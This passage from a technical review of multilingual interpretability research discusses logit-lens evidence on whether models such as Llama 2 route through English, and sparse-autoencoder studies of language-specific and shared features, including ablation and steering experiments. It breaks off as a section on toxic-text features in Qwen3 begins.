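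The English vector has the larger concept component, as Wendler and colleagues propose for a model trained mostly on English. The middle-layer state $h = (4, 0, 10)$ is neutral between the languages because its language component is zero, but it still gives "flower" a score of 12 and "花" a score of 8. Since probabilities grow exponentially with scores, "flower" is $e^4 \approx 55$ times as probable. If the late layers then add −5 to the language component, the scores become 7 and 13, and the Chinese word is much more probable.

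The lens would show English followed by Chinese, as it does in Llama 2, even though the model never translated anything. The lens can only represent a state as a ranking of vocabulary items, and no item stands for the concept of a flower independent of language. The exponential in the softmax also makes a moderate difference in direction look like near-certainty.

The same example can also be used against the concept-space account. If the third component, the 10, were a marker that the model sets only when it is working in English, the scores would be identical. In a real model, the output vectors cover every direction to some extent, but very unevenly, with a quarter of their principal components accounting for half of their variance. A neutral state and one that marks English in a poorly covered direction could therefore give nearly the same reading.

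### From single words to running text

Wu and colleagues tested whether the pattern Wendler and colleagues found with short, artificial prompts also appears in ordinary text. They ran Llama 3 on 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia and compared the probability of the next Chinese token with that of the first token of its English translation. In the early layers, neither was more probable than chance. From layer 17 until layer 31, almost the end of the model, the English token was more probable than the Chinese one.

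Their semantic hub hypothesis is that a model brings different kinds of input into one shared space, which can be read to some extent in the model's dominant language. They first checked for the shared space without the lens. They took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors at the end of the two sentences in each pair. In all the models they tested, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences were on average, most clearly in the middle layers. This independently supports the idea that sharing peaks in the middle layers, although similar vectors need not contain the same features.

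English words also appeared in less likely places. When Llama 2 processed a list of numbers in Python code, the middle layers raised the probability of "and" after each comma, where an English writer might put it. The final layers switched to the token that Python required. It seems more likely that the model represents "another item follows" in a general way, for which "and" is the closest word in its vocabulary, than that it translates Python into English.

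Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, came to the opposite conclusion from similar readings. They had four large models write 720 sentences each and looked at what the lens decoded as the models produced each word. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, for example, the English words for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun) appeared in the middle layers before the model produced the French ones. No English equivalents appeared before "du" and "le".

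To count such cases, Schut and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how closely each word matched the English words the lens had decoded, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (exact translation). They counted a score of 4 or 5 as routing through English. For Mandarin, the rates were 71 percent in Gemma 2 27B, 69 percent in Mixtral 8x22B, 55 percent in Llama 3.1 70B and 41 percent in Aya 23 35B, which Cohere trained on 23 languages. Most of the words routed through English were nouns and verbs. In Llama and Aya, prepositions, articles and other function words rarely passed through English.

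That difference is the study's most useful addition, because it rules out the simple view that the model writes a whole English sentence and then translates it. The difference is compatible with a shared concept space, since "lake" names a concept that other languages also have a word for, while "du" depends on French grammar. The percentages are harder to interpret. They count only English equivalents, so they don't measure how often a German or Spanish word appears in the intermediate layers before a French one. They also include some words that are spelled the same in both languages, like "water" in Dutch and English.

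*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the observation to models that work through a problem before answering. The models' internal predictions developed very similarly across languages and broadly followed the English pattern.

### Steering with English vectors

The lens can't show whether the model uses what the lens decodes, so both groups also intervened in the model's computation. Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama 3's internal vectors for "Good" and "Bad" and added it to the model's activations while it continued Spanish or Chinese reviews and posts. This shifted the sentiment of the text about as well as the same procedure with the Spanish words "Bueno" and "Malo" or the Chinese words "好" and "坏", with little damage to fluency. So the middle layers respond to a vector computed from English words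 even when the model is processing Chinese. Anthropic's swaps in Haiku also went from English into other languages, and left the same question open.

Schut and colleagues found that steering a model towards a word generally succeeded most often with a vector computed from English sentences, even when the output was in French, German, Dutch or Mandarin. They chose 72 words, such as "animal" and "thermodynamics", with ten sentences and ten open-ended prompts for each word in five languages. They used the sentences to compute a topic vector in each language. While the model continued a prompt, they added a topic vector and a second vector for the desired output language. They counted an attempt as successful if the target word appeared and the text didn't collapse into stuttering.

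They argue that in a universal space, vectors from every language should work equally well, so the models must be choosing their content words in an English-centred space. This contradicts only the strictest version of the shared-space hypothesis, which Wendler and colleagues don't hold. If English text produces the clearest concept vectors because the model has seen the most of it, English should also work best for steering in a shared space. In the example above, an English sentence would yield a larger first component.

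The words also differ in token length. In Llama 3.1, the English target words average 1.39 tokens, compared with 1.80 for Mandarin and about 2.1 for German. In Mixtral, the Mandarin words average 3.52 tokens. A concept spread over several tokens is harder to capture in a single vector, so part of the advantage of English may come from its lower token counts rather than from concepts being represented in English.

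Two further results from the same study suggest that the shared component is large. Topic vectors for the same word in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and adding a language vector could bring them closer. The researchers also blended the internal states for the same question about a capital city, asked in two languages. Accuracy generally stayed between the model's accuracies in the two languages, and the blending mainly changed the language of the answer. All four models leaned towards answering in English, much as Haiku does by default.

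Schut and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile their conclusion with that of Wendler and colleagues. A model may encode a concept in a language-neutral form without using that form to generate text, or single-word tasks and open-ended writing may work differently. Neither explanation has been decisively tested. The disagreement is smaller than the papers' titles suggest, since both groups accept that the middle layers favour English, but only partly.

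### Models trained on Japanese, Chinese or a mixture

If English appears because it dominates the training data, training on a different mix of languages should produce a different intermediate language. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three models with 13 billion parameters: Llama 2, Swallow and LLM-jp. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on text that was 90 percent Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

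On Japanese prompts, the lens showed English in Llama 2's middle layers, a mix of English and Japanese in Swallow, and almost only Japanese in LLM-jp on the copying and cloze tasks. Comparing Llama 2 with Swallow is especially informative because Swallow was built from Llama 2.

In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the same group widened the test to eight models specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. In models that began as English ones, the middle layers still decoded mostly into English, with some of the new language mixed in. In models trained on a balanced mixture of languages from the start, they decoded mainly into the specialised language. Wu and colleagues found the reverse of Llama's pattern in Baichuan 2, a model with mostly Chinese training data. When it read English text, its middle layers were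 closer to Chinese words than to English ones.

The results are less clear for models trained on many languages. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) applied the lens to 54 translation tasks. When the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 translated from English into Chinese, its middle and late layers gave some probability to several languages at once, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English still received the most.

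| Model | Training text | Language of the middle layers under the lens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 89.7 percent English, 0.1 percent Japanese | English | Zhong and colleagues |
| Swallow 13B | Llama 2, then 90 percent Japanese and 10 percent English | English and Japanese | Zhong and colleagues |
| LLM-jp-3 13B | 45.8 percent English, 48.6 percent Japanese | Mostly Japanese on Japanese prompts | Zhong and colleagues |
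| Baichuan 2 7B | Mostly Chinese | Chinese, even on English text | Wu and colleagues |
| Aya 23 8B | Balanced between many languages | Several, with English strongest | Trinley and colleagues |
| BLOOM 7B | Relatively balanced between many languages | None clearly | Wu and colleagues |

Results from BLOOM help distinguish between a pivot language and a shared space. The lens decoded its middle layers mostly into symbols with no clear meaning, yet sentences and their translations still had similar vectors there, as they did in Llama. So a model can represent languages in a shared way without any one of them appearing as an intermediary, and the lens would not reveal that sharing.

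Across these models, the intermediate language follows the training mixture, so English has no special role in how language models work. But the mixture may not be the only cause. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and encodes many Japanese characters as raw bytes, while Swallow has about 43,000 tokens and LLM-jp about 97,000. A larger Japanese vocabulary lets the lens decode more Japanese words, whatever language the concepts are closest to. Zhong and colleagues partly allowed for this by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a word, but that calculation tends to favour languages whose words need fewer tokens.

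The intermediate language also changes with the task. In Zhong and colleagues' translation experiments, LLM-jp's middle layers gave more probability to Japanese when the target was Chinese and more to English when the target was French. In the balanced models, the probability of a language close to the source often peaked in an earlier layer than that of a language close to the target. A fixed pivot language wouldn't produce these shifts, but a shared concept space might, if traces of the source and target languages influence which language's words a concept is decoded into.

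In a 2024 study, Zhong and colleagues took 30 English words with Japanese equivalents and averaged the change in Swallow's internal vector between layer 26, where English was most probable, and layer 40, the last. Adding this average to the vector at layer 26 was enough to turn the most probable tokens from English into Japanese. Translating word by word would require a different change for each word, so the result suggests that language is a separate component added to the concept, as in the formula that Dumas and colleagues proposed, at least for the common words in this sample.

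### When the content is English too

Some evidence suggests that English affects more than the choice of words. Zhong and colleagues asked the three models, in Japanese, in which month the school year starts in Japan (the answer is April). Llama 2's middle layers favoured September, the usual month in the United States, and April became the favoured answer only near the final layers. September appeared in only one layer of Swallow and not at all in LLM-jp.

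For the 2025 study, the group wrote 49 questions of this kind and replaced the name of the country with "our country". When they asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama 2 answered with the Japanese word for "English", while the Japanese-specialised models answered "Japanese".

A neutral concept that merely lies close to English words wouldn't explain these errors, because September and April are different concepts in every language. The errors are therefore better evidence of English influence than "flower" is, but they could occur without a pivot through English. A model with one shared store of facts, learned mostly from American text, would also initially favor September. The sample is small too, with 49 questions and one country per language. The findings do show that representations can be shared across languages without being neutral between cultures.

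### How far the reading depends on the lens

The standard lens applies the last layer's decoder to vectors from other layers, where it may not fit. A tuned lens corrects for this by learning a transformation for each layer that predicts the final layer's vector from that layer's. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use a tuned lens. Because the final answer is in Chinese, it would learn to turn an English-like state into a Chinese word, hiding the English-like state they wanted to observe.

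*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* compared the methods on up to 12 models and 27 languages. On open-ended questions, the standard lens gave far more weight to English, while the tuned lens mostly showed the language of the task. A third method learned where the vectors for text in each language typically lie at each layer, then checked which region a new vector fell into, without decoding any words. It found that languages mixed in earlier layers and that English was less dominant. The results differed most for models of medium multilingual ability such as Llama 3.1, whose middle-layer vectors looked strongly English through the lens but were already closest to the region for the task's language.

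Even when a lens is fitted carefully, the language of the fitting text can affect the language of the tokens it decodes. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) fitted the same type of lens once on English text and once on Chinese text. For Ministral 3 8B, the two versions gave different most probable tokens on 64 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the layer. Two versions fitted on different samples of the same language differed on 1 to 10 percent. On 39 of 80 prompts for a Qwen model, the English version decoded Latin script and the Chinese version decoded Chinese characters from the same internal state. This split became less frequent with more fitting text. The standard lens isn't fitted on separate text, so this problem doesn't apply to Wendler and colleagues' readings, but it shows that a token's language may reveal little about the internal state it was decoded from.

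Some of the English may not be a translation of the answer. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) measured the total probability of English function words, such as articles and prepositions, while a model translated from English into Norwegian Nynorsk. The total climbed from about 1 percent at layer 16 to 47 percent at layer 22, then fell to 3 percent by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at 5 to 10 percent until layer 23 and reached 97 percent at layer 33. The study interprets the earlier rise in English as a general lean towards English and other widely used Latin-script languages before the model commits to the target language. Activation-patching experiments gave similar timings. Because the source language was English, some of this lean may come from the prompt, but it looks more like Haiku's English default than a word-for-word pivot.

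The lens supports three narrower conclusions. First, in models trained mostly on English, the meaning of the answer can often be decoded before its language is settled, which is hard to explain if each language has entirely separate machinery. Second, the target language tends to dominate only in the late layers. Third, English words are closer to the intermediate states than their equivalents in other languages are, as we would expect if the models defaulted to English. The lens provides little evidence on whether larger models share more across languages. Results for Llama 2 were much the same at all three sizes, and *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) hypothesises that larger models rely more on separate spaces for each language.

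Decoding intermediate layers into words cannot distinguish an English pivot from a shared space biased towards English, because in either case "flower" would appear in the intermediate layers before the model outputs "花". A pivot would need English-specific components, and it should fail if researchers remove them while leaving the concept intact. To find such components, researchers can look for features that respond to one language and not to others.

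## Features specific to one language in Gemma and Llama

A feature is specific to a language if it is active on text in that language and almost never on text in any other. Researchers have found a handful of such features per language in several Gemma and Llama models, and removing them harms the model's predictions mainly in that language. Most of these features seem to mark which language or script the text is in. A model that shared every concept between languages would need such markers too, so these findings don't clearly support the separate-machinery hypothesis.

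### The entropy score for neurons

Researchers looked for language-specific neurons before they looked for language-specific features. In 2024, Tang et al. and Kojima et al. identified neurons that respond mainly to one language, and showed that changing them could change the language a model writes in. Kojima et al. trained classifiers to tell languages apart from neuron activations. Tang et al. ranked neurons with an entropy score that later studies adapted to features.

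For each neuron, they measured $p_k$, the share of tokens in language $k$ on which its activation was above zero. They then divided these shares by their sum and computed

$$H = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k, \qquad p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

If a neuron is active on 76 percent of Chinese tokens, 2 percent of English tokens and 2 percent of French tokens, its normalised shares are 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025, and its entropy is about 0.23. A neuron that is equally active in all three languages has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10.

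The score ignores how often a neuron is active overall, so a neuron that fired only on a single Chinese token would have an entropy of zero. Tang and colleagues therefore dropped neurons that were rarely active in every language, then kept the 1 percent with the lowest entropy. A fixed quota selects the same number of neurons no matter how specific they are. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, also note that a selected neuron can belong to several languages at once. Neurons are often polysemantic, so a "Korean neuron" may do other things as well. Because of these problems, several groups turned to SAE features.

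### Ranking features by mean activation

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a simpler score based on how strongly a feature is active. If $\mu_s^L$ is the mean activation of feature $s$ over text in language $L$, and there are $K$ languages, its monolinguality is

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L} \mu_s^I$$

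For example, a feature that averages 12 on Chinese, 1.5 on Japanese and 0 on French and Spanish has a Chinese score of 12 − 0.5 = 11.5. The score can be misleading because it is a difference, not a ratio. A feature that averages 60 on Chinese and 45 on each of the other languages would score 15 and rank higher, although it is very active in every language.

Deng and colleagues computed the score on 100 sentences in each of ten languages: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Chinese and Arabic. The sentences came from Flores-200, a collection of translations of the same English texts. The researchers used the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and the Llama Scope ones for Llama 3.1 8B.

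For most languages, a single feature at each layer scored far above the rest, and for some a second also stood out. Feature 13788 at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, for instance, was highly active on Chinese and barely active on the other languages. English was different, so Deng and colleagues left it out of their later experiments.

They then checked whether each feature responds only to words in its language. They used GPT-4o to write sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. At the end of a Spanish sentence, a French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more than the same noun did alone, though less than a Spanish noun did. The Spanish context also weakened the French or Korean feature. Both effects were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. There were only five sentences per language, but the pattern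 was similar in all three models. The features evidently respond to the surrounding text as well as to the word.

### Removing a language's features

To test whether the model uses the features, Deng and colleagues removed their directions from the residual stream:

$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top}x$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The operation subtracts the part of the vector $x$ that lies along that direction. They removed a language's top two features from one layer at a time and measured the change in cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

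Subtracting these feature directions raised the loss much more on text in the target language than on text in the others, although the increase varied a lot between layers. This is good evidence that the model depends on the directions, but slightly weaker evidence about the features themselves. Feature directions aren't exactly perpendicular, so subtracting one also removes a little of what other features contribute.

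In some layers, removing both French features raised the loss on French by more than the sum of their separate effects, which Deng and colleagues call synergy. On Spanish and Japanese, the joint effect was roughly equal to the sum. A plausible explanation is that the two features are redundant. If later layers can use either one to identify the text as French, removing only one does little harm.

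The same experiment shows that a feature with a high score for one language isn't always exclusive to it. Removing French features also noticeably damaged Spanish at some layers of Gemma 2 2B. At six layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, so it may respond to something the two languages share.

Deng and colleagues also used the features to steer the output language. A standard method is to take the difference between a model's average activations in two languages and add this steering vector at every token. Deng and colleagues added it only at tokens where the top two features of the original language were active. They applied their version at three consecutive layers and compared it with the standard method applied at one layer. The standard method worked worse when applied at several layers.

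At continuing a text in a different language, their version succeeded more often in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language. In 25 of the 27, it did less damage to the model's predictions in other languages. For Chinese, the success rate rose from 77 to 91 percent in Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 85 to 72 percent in Gemma 2 2B. However, the features only determined when to steer. The vector that changed the language came from ordinary averages, so these results are little evidence of whether the features control the output language.

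### The entropy score for features

Andrylie and colleagues applied the entropy approach to dictionaries trained on MLP outputs. They mainly studied Llama 3.2 1B, using dictionaries with about 131,000 features at each of its 16 layers, and repeated some experiments on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used 15 languages, including Hindi, Thai, Turkish, Bulgarian and Korean.

SAE features are active much less often than neurons, so Tang and colleagues' frequency threshold would have excluded almost none of them. Instead, a feature had to be active on more than 10 percent of tokens and in at least 98 percent of examples in some language. It counted as specific to that language if its activation rate in every other language was less than half as high. For example, a feature active on 40 percent of Thai tokens could count as specific to Thai only if it was active on less than 20 percent of tokens in every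 other language.

Of about two million features, 540 qualified, or roughly two per language per layer. Most were in the middle and late layers, and the Gemma models showed a similar trend. Another 503 features met the frequency requirement but were shared by more than one language. Those shared by two to eight languages were also mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early and middle layers. These results fit the claim that language-specific processing increases towards the output, but they don't show the separate rise near the input that Anthropic reported for Haiku.

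The counts per language probably reflect the dictionary as well as the model. English, German, French, Spanish and Italian had fewer specific features than the other ten languages, even though the dictionary was trained only on text in these five, 74 percent of it English. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that English features may be more fine-grained. If so, each would be active on fewer tokens and could fall below the 10 percent threshold. A language that the dictionary barely covers may instead get a few broad features that are active on nearly all text in that language.

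An automated labelling method suggested that some of the 540 features represent cultural knowledge. It linked two Korean features to King Sejong and the invention of the Hangul alphabet, a Thai feature to the word "Thailand" and a Portuguese feature to "Brazil". These labels can't describe what the features usually do. To be selected, the Korean features had to be active in at least 98 percent of the Korean examples, and very few of those can have been about King Sejong. The labels are based on the passages where a feature is most active. Critics raised the same problem about the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

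A feature specific to one language can still activate strongly on another. A Turkish feature at layer 10 was most active on verb endings in Romance languages, and a Japanese one at layer 8 was strongly active on pieces of Bulgarian words. This can happen because the entropy score measures how often a feature is active, not how strongly.

### Features compared with neurons

Andrylie and colleagues suppressed each language's features in Llama 3.2 1B by subtracting a fifth of their maximum activation at every token. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose mainly in the target language. Suppressing language-specific neurons in the same way had smaller effects that spread more to other languages. Counting which language's features were active identified a text's language nearly as well as fastText, a standard language classifier, while counting neurons did poorly. In the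 Gemma models, the two counts identified languages with broadly similar accuracy, so the advantage of features over neurons may depend on the model or the dictionary.

Adding the features instead of subtracting them could make the model write in the target language without any prompt. When it wrote code, it sometimes kept the programming syntax in English and put the comments in the target language. Stronger interventions changed the language more often but also produced more incoherent text.

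The effects look less selective on XWinograd, a reasoning test in which a model chooses between two possible completions of a sentence. Suppressing the Japanese features at all layers reduced Llama's accuracy on the English version from 81 to 52 percent, close to chance. Suppressing the Portuguese features had a similar effect, while suppressing the French ones made no difference. Suppressing any one language's features only at layers 3 to 13 hardly changed English accuracy.

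This doesn't necessarily mean that English reasoning relies on Japanese features. The intervention subtracts a fixed amount at every token, even where the feature is inactive. On English text, this pushes the model into a state it would never normally reach. Deng and colleagues removed only the amount present, which is a fairer test of selectivity.

### Finding features from one language alone

The methods described so far require text in many languages. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) needed only about 100 sentences in the target language and sequences of random tokens from the model's vocabulary. They kept the features active in nearly all of the sentences and discarded any also active in nearly all of the random sequences. They tested the method on Gemma 3 1B and 4B and on Llama 3.1 8B, using published dictionaries for the residual stream.

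Random sequences belong to no language, so a feature that is active on them is responding to something more general, even if it is also active throughout one language's text. Features discarded for this reason included one that was active on 88 percent of tokens and another that responded to headings and punctuation. At a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, this step removed almost all of the candidates and typically left fewer than five per language. Without it, steering with the selected features was about 18 times less likely to produce the target language.

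The filter would also let through a feature that responded to coherent text in any language, or one that responded to Chinese characters in general. Wong and colleagues therefore compared the features across English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese. The strongest feature for each language was active almost only on that language, except for the English one, which was barely active even on English.

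Removing the top two features, one layer at a time, selectively raised the loss in the target language, as in Deng and colleagues' experiment. The effect was generally larger in later layers. Removing the English features changed almost nothing. Wong and colleagues suggest that information specific to English may be spread over many features and mixed with general concepts.

They also steered with the features themselves, which tests the features' influence more directly than using them as a switch. They asked each model to translate an English sentence without naming the target language, then added the feature directions for one of twelve languages. Their score multiplied the share of outputs in the right language by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Steering with the features averaged 21.8, compared with 20.5 for the standard steering vector and 1.6 without steering.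 Naming the language in the prompt scored higher, at 30.8. In Llama, steering with only the strongest feature gave good results.

### What the selection rules leave out

| Study | Activations | Rule for selecting a feature | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B | Largest difference in mean activation between one language and the rest | One or two stand out per language at each layer |
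| Andrylie and colleagues | MLP outputs of Llama 3.2 1B | Active in 98 percent of examples in one language; less than half as often in any other | 540, or about two per language per layer |
| Wong and colleagues | Residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B | Active in nearly all sentences in one language, but not in nearly all random sequences | Usually fewer than five per language at the layer examined |

The three studies arrived at similar numbers even though they selected features by different rules, but all three rules favour features that are active throughout a language. A feature for the French word "petit" alone would be inactive in most French sentences, so Andrylie and colleagues' rule and Wong and colleagues' rule would both exclude it. It would also score low on monolinguality. If its activation was 50 on "petit" and the word made up one token in a thousand, its mean activation on French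 would be 0.05.

The separate-machinery hypothesis predicts features specific to one language, and the small counts don't show that such features are rare. The counts are also consistent with the overlap in Haiku, where many of the features active on a paragraph were not active on its translation. Some of those could be narrow features for particular words or phrases in one language, which these methods would not find.

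### Writing Hindi in Latin letters

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model represents a language independently of its script, as the names "Hindi feature" and "Chinese feature" suggest. They converted text in nine languages, including Hindi, Russian, Korean and Chinese, into Latin letters, keeping the words and their order the same. They then used the entropy score to select language-associated neurons and SAE features separately for the original and romanised text, and compared the two sets.

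The Jaccard overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3 in Llama 3.2 1B, for both neurons and features. It should have been much higher if the selected units represented the language itself. Overlap with the English set was close to zero, so the model did not process romanised Hindi as English either. Even removing the accents from the romanised text changed most of the selected units. Gemma 2 2B gave similar results, and overlap remained low in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The larger models could translate romanised text reasonably well, so a failure to understand it doesn't explain the difference.

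In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between features stayed low at every depth. Low overlap is unsurprising in the first layers, because different scripts produce different tokens. The overlap between neurons rose in the middle layers, but only to about 0.3.

Part of the difference may come from the selection procedure. Whether a feature counts as specific to Hindi depends on the languages it is compared with, and in the romanised run those were all in Latin letters too. A feature that responded to Hindi in both scripts could therefore pass the test in one run and fail it in the other. This probably does not explain the whole difference, because Spanish, which is already written in Latin letters, had a higher overlap between the runs.

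Karne (2026) raises another objection in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, pointing out that romanised text is largely artificial and rare in training data. Karne found that the same Serbian sentences share most of their active features across Serbian's two everyday scripts. The two results are compatible because Karne compared all active features, while Verma and colleagues compared only those selected by the entropy score. A sentence can keep most of its features when the script changes, even if the few that identify its language are replaced.

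### Language, script or familiar words

These features must track more than script. Deng and colleagues found separate features for Spanish and Portuguese, and Wong and colleagues found them for Portuguese, German and Polish, although all of these languages use the Latin alphabet. The features also don't seem to represent a language independently of how it is written, because romanisation would then have changed them less.

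A third possibility is that these features respond to tokens that are common in a language. Verma and colleagues tested this by shuffling the words in each sentence, which destroys most of the grammar but keeps the words. Most of the selected features stayed the same. The overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai, Korean and Chinese. It was somewhat lower for several Latin-script languages in Llama 3.2 1B, which would make sense if those languages share many tokens and token order helps to tell them apart.

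Familiar tokens could also explain the results on romanisation, because the model has rarely seen the tokens of romanised Hindi in Hindi text. They can't explain why a Korean noun activates the Spanish feature after a Spanish sentence, unless the model also carries information forward from earlier words. Most likely, these features build up evidence about the language from the tokens so far, with a distinctive script counting as very strong evidence.

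Some units do seem to reflect more than surface form. Those that Verma and colleagues selected in both scripts were better than the rest at predicting properties of a language such as its family and syntax. The evidence on whether the model relies on them is mixed. When the researchers replaced the activations of neurons selected in both scripts with their averages from English text, perplexity on Hindi barely changed. Doing the same to neurons selected only for Hindi in its native script multiplied perplexity by 7.7 in Llama 3 8B but cut it to 0.31 of its normal value in Llama 3.2 1B, a drop the researchers attribute to the model switching to English. They conclude from their word-order experiment that the units least affected by surface changes matter most for generating text, but the romanisation experiment suggests the opposite.

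The choice of script also appears to be partly separate from the content. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) reports that adding a single direction to a model's activations changed the script of its output while largely preserving the meaning. Copying the activity of as few as five late attention heads had a similar effect on the script, and the same heads worked across unrelated languages and writing systems.

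### Why language-specific features are compatible with shared concepts

A model with fully shared concepts would still have to represent whether to answer in French or Chinese. The features in this section are good candidates for the language part, $z_\ell$, in Dumas and colleagues' formula. There are few of them, they are active whatever the text is about, and adding them can change the output language. The French features in Haiku's antonym circuit had a similar role.

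The ablation results are consistent with this too. If the model no longer represents a text as French, it will assign too much probability to words in other languages, and its loss on French will rise even if its concepts are intact. Damage to French concepts would also raise the loss, so to tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether the model still gives the right answer in the wrong language.

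English again looks like the default. It has few clear markers, and removing them makes little difference, whereas removing the markers of other languages does harm. *The Latin Substrate* reports that output in non-Latin scripts depends on compact, identifiable mechanisms, while those for Latin script are more spread out. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that Haiku relies on additional features to answer in French. But the evidence is indirect, because dictionaries trained mostly on English may split English into finer features, leaving no single one to find.

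The weak effect of removing English features doesn't count against an English pivot, because researchers select features that are active only on English. If a model converted Chinese into English internally, the features involved would also be active on Chinese text, so this method would discard them. Any trace of a pivot would be among the features English shares with other languages.

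## Features shared across languages in open models

Other researchers have found features in Llama, Aya, Gemma and Qwen that respond to the same grammatical category or the same content in different languages, including languages with different scripts. These findings confirm for open models the first of Anthropic's claims, that shared features exist. The size of the shared part is much harder to determine, because estimates depend on how researchers count.

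### Grammar in Llama 3 and Aya 23

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features for number, gender, tense and other grammatical concepts. They compared Llama 3 and Aya 23, using the version of each with 8 billion parameters. More than 90 percent of Llama 3's training text was English. They tested the 23 languages that Aya 23 supports, which include Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese. They trained one SAE per model on the residual stream at layer 16, halfway through the model.

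The sentences came from Universal Dependencies, a collection that labels the grammatical properties of every word. For each concept and language, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the concept is present. French plurals and Turkish plurals therefore had separate probes. They then estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to a probe's score, using a fast approximation to activation patching called attribution patching:

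$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $m$ is the probe's score, $a_{\text{clean}}$ is the feature's activation on a text with the concept, and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is its activation on a comparison text without it. If the activation falls from 5 to 1 and the score rises by 0.3 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is −1.2. The slope can vary between the two activations, so the researchers calculated it at ten points in that range.

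A few features had most of the influence on each probe. Brinkmann and colleagues kept the 32 most influential features for each concept and language and measured the Jaccard overlap between languages. For some concepts it reached 50 percent, which means about 21 of the 32 features were shared. Two sets of 32 drawn at random from the dictionary of about 33,000 features would almost never share any. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender.

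Overlap was higher for concepts that more languages mark, such as number. It was also largely the same in the two models, so a model doesn't seem to need balanced training text to share grammatical features between languages.

These features might respond to something more general than a particular concept, such as any inflected word. To check this, the researchers compared the multilingual features for different grammatical values, such as masculine and past tense. The overlap averaged 13.9 percent, but it was 40.6 percent for masculine and singular, which many languages express in a single form, like the French pronoun "il". Most of the shared features therefore seem tied to particular concepts.

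### Removing and amplifying grammatical features

Brinkmann and colleagues called a feature multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages. When they removed all multilingual features for a concept, the average performance of the Llama 3 probes fell to 61 percent, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter lowered it to 64 percent. The probes depended much less on features influential in only one language.

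However, the probes are the researchers' own classifiers, not part of Llama. The experiment shows which features carry the grammatical information, but the model might not use them. The researchers found features that strongly affected a probe but had little effect on the text the model wrote.

They therefore also tested the features during translation between English, French, German and Turkish. For each concept, they picked one multilingual feature and set it to a multiple of its maximum activation as the model produced each word. They used a probe to check whether the finished translation had changed, for instance from present to past tense. They ran the model on the translation again without the intervention and applied the probe to that run, so the probe could not simply detect the altered activation.

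Changing a single feature often changed the intended grammatical property and rarely affected the others, but some concepts often required changing more than one feature. The researchers had to tune the strength for each concept and language, and some interventions produced nonsense. As with Anthropic's synonym swap, the strengths needed were often far above normal, so it is uncertain how much the features contribute at their normal strengths.

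### From plurals to bridges

Shared features are easier to find for grammar than for particular objects and places. Plurals and past tenses occur in a large share of all sentences, so even a small dictionary trained mostly on English will learn features for them, whereas a particular bridge or village may appear once in millions of words. There are also far fewer grammatical categories than objects and places, so a model saves less capacity by sharing a feature for any one object or place across languages.

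Grammar is a harder test of shared features than concepts like "dog", because languages divide up tense, case and gender differently. Finnish has many more cases than German, and nouns with the same meaning can be masculine in one language and feminine in a related one. If models share features even for these categories, one might expect them to share features for dogs and bridges too.

That inference is plausible but indirect. A plural feature may represent the concept of "more than one", or it may only help the model choose word endings. The results on gender are some evidence against a strict English pivot. English marks gender on little more than a few pronouns, so translating a French sentence into English would lose most of its grammatical gender, but Llama 3 still has gender features shared across languages halfway through the network.

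### Toxic text in 13 languages

In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team looked for features of toxic text in Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B. It used toxic and harmless texts in 13 languages, including English, Russian, French, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Amharic. For each language, it set aside 4,000 texts for finding features and 1,000 for testing, and half of each set was toxic.

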